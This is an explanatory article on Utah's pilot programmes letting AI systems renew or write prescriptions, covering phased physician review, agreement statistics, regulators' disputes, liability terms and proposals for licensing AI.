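The office's main defence is that people already renew prescriptions with little information. A Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. Clinicians covering for a colleague often work through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Requiring the full record would therefore hold Doctronic to a higher standard than several ordinary ways of renewing a prescription.

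The point is fair, but according to the memorandum, the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past results matter most in the care of long-term conditions, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

The office considered three options. It could forbid renewals unless Doctronic obtained the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. It could have Doctronic recommend both and note the reason when a patient declined. Or it could change nothing. It chose the second, because a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate, 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

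The memorandum also argues that a strict requirement would add little safety, since the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes spironolactone, a drug for which doctors usually monitor potassium and kidney function. The memorandum even asks for blood tests for patients taking several other listed drugs. For chlorthalidone, which makes the body shed salt and water, it calls for a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90. Drug-by-drug rules like these seem better than requiring a record for every patient or for none, and spironolactone would be an obvious drug to add.

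### Three phases, and 250 of what

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Under the signed text, the first phase covers 250 patients in total, unless the director of the AI office has amended the plan in writing. The text does not mention classes of medication in this connection, and Michelle Mello of Stanford also reads it as 250 patients in total in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Press reports describe a larger first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on Politico, reports that physicians review the first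 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would make 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes on the drug list.

The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. Five of the 192 drugs thin the blood or stop platelets from clumping. If each patient asked for one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, physicians would see only six or seven renewals of those drugs before prior review ended, whereas a count by class would guarantee 250.

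There is similar confusion about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every decision.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) makes leaving the first phase conditional on consistent safety, so reaching 250 patients is not enough. The agreement itself lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

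The pilot was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. A Hungarian news report from October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), also describes a doctor approving every renewal, though it may draw on older information. The agreement ran for twelve months from signature, to late October 2026, and could be extended once by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still available on 19 November, which suggests the state granted the extension.

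### The first five months

In May the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the other 9 per cent. They judged 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

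The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If there were 200 recommended renewals, the 91 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Doctronic prefers a figure of 97 per cent, which is the share of all recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one approved. The second physician reviewed a case when the first wanted more information. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, and some of those might have drawn objections too.

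The state makes a better argument in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, which report that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91 per cent agreement may be close to the best that any prescriber could achieve. But two physicians can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not take account of a blood result it had not found. They may also have deferred to the AI's recommendation. The pilot therefore needs to measure patient outcomes as well as whether the reviewers agreed.

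In the first three months of Doctronic's pilot, neither the company nor the public reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between the AI and physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing the system, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

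The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had given the state, and the public radio station KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, the data show 2,317 refill requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72 per cent in the earlier results. The two figures may count different things, because the later one may include requests that never reached a recommendation, for example when a patient failed the identity check, asked for a drug that isn't on the list or gave up halfway.

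### What changes when review comes afterwards

The five-month rates give an idea of what would happen to 1,000 requests that did reach a decision:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agrees | 655 |
| Renew | Wants more information first | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Agrees | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Finds this overly cautious | 87 |

In the first phase, the 65 patients whose renewals raised questions wait while the physician finds out more. In the second, all 65 renewals go to the pharmacy before the physician raises the same questions. In the third, a random review of 5 to 10 per cent would include only three to six of the 65, and no physician would look at the rest.

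Most of these renewals were probably harmless. A second physician would have approved about 43 of the 65, but neither physician would have approved the other 22 on the available information. A renewal is also easier to correct than a new prescription. The man on spironolactone was already taking it, so waiting two days for a physician to call him adds little risk, and leaving him without the drug could also harm him. Retrospective review is therefore more defensible here than it would be for an AI that started patients on new drugs.

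The value of this review still depends on how soon the physician does it. The licensing division says that review in the second phase must come soon after the renewal, but the agreement sets no deadline. A patient who has collected a 90-day supply has little reason to contact anyone for three months, so a late review could leave a mistake uncorrected for most of that time.

These rates may change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more requests, in response to the escalations that physicians found too cautious. That would spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary wait, but it could also add to the 65. The office has said it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

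There are also too few patients to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1.2 per cent, and after another 1,000 patients without serious harm it could still be about 0.24 per cent. At that rate, a service that renewed prescriptions for 100,000 people would seriously harm about 240 of them.

### The medical board, the state and the American College of Physicians

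On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the programme. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, because a patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or have started another drug that interacts with the first. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

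The AI office and the licensing division refused the next day. They said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also pointed out that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting, and offered to review the data with the board.

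The reply is convincing for the first phase, but it relies on a safeguard that the pilot is designed to remove, so it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which is to renewals without a clinician. The state had a stronger response on cooperation. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that it had since set up a working group with the board.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, took a more conditional position in June. It accepts that AI may help with routine administrative work, but wants the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair, with physician oversight and a way to report harm. The college warns that agreement rates alone do not show safety, and that tests should also look for missed problems and for worse results among disadvantaged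 groups. It also raises concerns about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output, which would inflate the agreement rate in the first phase.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, is even more sceptical. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools must meet the same high standards as humans if they are to practise medicine on their own, and he doesn't think they can.

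### The case on access

Doctronic's argument starts with the harm caused by missed medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths occur in the United States each year because people don't take their drugs as prescribed, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. In its proposal to the state, the company noted that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A renewal through Doctronic costs $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, and the service is open at night.

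The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* adds that renewals take minutes and free physicians for other work. This is a strong case for AI renewals when someone has run out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for six weeks. A fair comparison has to weigh the AI's errors against the prescriptions that would otherwise have lapsed.

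No one knows how many lapses the pilot prevents. The estimate of 125,000 deaths covers all the reasons people miss their medicine, and the friction Pavelle describes includes drug prices that patients can't afford, which a cheap renewal doesn't lower. In the spring the AI office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though it had heard anecdotes about multilingual support, immediate answers and more thorough medical histories.

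Doctronic also cites its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of them, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug still suits a patient. Becker's Hospital Review reported Oskowitz's claim that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which goes far beyond this evidence.

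Many of the benefits are available without ending the physician's prior review. In the first phase, patients already get a cheap service that takes requests at any hour and collects their history for the doctor. Removing prior review saves the physician's time and whatever time the patient spends waiting for approval. The agreement calls for measuring the time from request to pharmacy only in the third phase, after prior review has ended. If Doctronic measured it now, the state could see whether approval takes ten minutes or two days, and whether removing it would help patients much.

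### Legion Health and the October pilots

Utah's later agreements vary in what the AI may do and in how soon review falls away.

| Company | What the AI may do | Prior review | Retrospective review | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 patients | 1,000 patients | 5 to 10 per cent, monthly |
| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | 250 requests, over 98 per cent agreement | 1,000 requests, over 99 per cent agreement | Random sample, monthly |
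| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne treatments | 100 patients | 400 patients, weekly | At least 10 per cent, monthly |

Legion's agreement covers drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce lists the conditions that send a patient straight to a human clinician, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. The AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives.

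Legion also has to meet pass marks, which Doctronic's agreement does not set. Its reviewers must agree with more than 98 per cent of 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and with more than 99 per cent of 1,000, which allows at most nine. At the five-month rates, Doctronic's first reviewers would have questioned about 22 of every 250 recommended renewals. Even the more generous figure of 97 per cent agreement would mean seven or eight disagreements, so Doctronic would fail Legion's first test if the state counted agreement the same way for both companies. Pass marks have a weakness when the reviewers work for the company being tested, because they can help it pass by objecting less.

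Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI writes a patient's first prescription. HealthDay reports that the service began on 5 October 2026. It is for adults with mild to moderate acne. A patient scans their face with a phone app and enters a medical history. The software rates the acne from clear to severe, chooses one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's, since no clinician has already diagnosed the patient, yet its prior review ends after 100 patients. The company argues that its drugs are much safer. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop applying the cream. This is a reasonable basis for lighter review of the treatment, but a weaker one for lighter review of the diagnosis, because another skin condition can look like acne and 100 patients may include few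 such cases. Delayed care also does less harm in mild acne than in heart failure, so the main argument for Nolla is its price. The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist.

The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the medical board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October programme also brings in outside evaluators.

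Two other companies received approval on the same day. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, after checking for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review them at first. Both companies need written permission from the regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring permission is better than relying on a fixed number of patients alone, because somebody has to look at the results and decide.

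### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Suppose the man's potassium was already high, the AI renewed his spironolactone without that information, and he collapsed a week later. The agreement with Doctronic suspends the licensing division's powers but not his right to sue. It also requires Doctronic to cover the state's losses from claims arising from the company's work in the pilot.

When the AI office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that the service did not create a doctor-patient relationship. They also limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would exceed $200 only for a patient who renewed more than 50 prescriptions in six months. Yet Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that Doctronic carried malpractice insurance that held its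 AI to the same standard as a physician.

The office argued that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement and should be liable for it. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals under the pilot from the limit on damages. In its slides for the medical board, the state listed updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

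Deleting a disclaimer removes one obstacle to a claim, but a court would still have to decide what standard of care applies to software and who breached it. Mello considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients. The waiver binds only the licensing division, so the man could still try to sue the doctor named on his prescription, and that doctor might reply that they never saw the case. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says its prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name although no person writes them.

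Pharmacists use the name on a prescription to know whom to call, and patients use it to know who made the decision. If no person made the decision, a more accurate label would list the company, the AI system and its version, and a clinician on duty to answer questions. A doctor's name could then appear only on prescriptions a doctor had reviewed.

The man would also need evidence. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, which could show what the AI asked him and what he answered. But the agreement exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that requires a provider to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, so he might have to go to court to see the log. Requiring Doctronic to give patients the records of their own renewals would cost little and would make the right to sue more useful.

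### Licensing software like a doctor

The suspension of the rules lasts only twelve months, so Utah is considering what might replace it. In a Health Affairs article, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania proposes a licensing framework for AI. He argues that as these tools come to work like clinicians, medicine needs common standards for deciding when a tool is ready to practise. Standards for doctors, he says, arose to protect patients from people with uneven training.

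One of four possible models in the state's slides is a version of this idea, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline the AI afterwards. The other three are AI supervised by a physician, a framework based on clinical trials, and oversight throughout a system's life that tracks adverse outcomes and changes in performance. Lawmakers in Idaho and other states are preparing licensing bills like Iowa's, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*.

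Doctronic's three phases already resemble a residency, in which a senior doctor checks everything at first and less later on. The comparison is weaker after qualification, because a company can replace the model behind its service overnight, while a doctor who passes an examination remains the same person. Mello describes a related danger, scope creep, in which a vendor may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once its system has proved safe.

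A licence would therefore have to cover a specific version of the system and a specific list of drugs. After a major change to either, the company could return to prior review for a set number of patients, with reviewers it does not employ. This would slow improvements, including ones that make renewals safer, so the number of patients should depend on the risk of the drugs. Adding a vitamin to Doctronic's list might require almost no extra review, but adding an injectable drug would require a lot.
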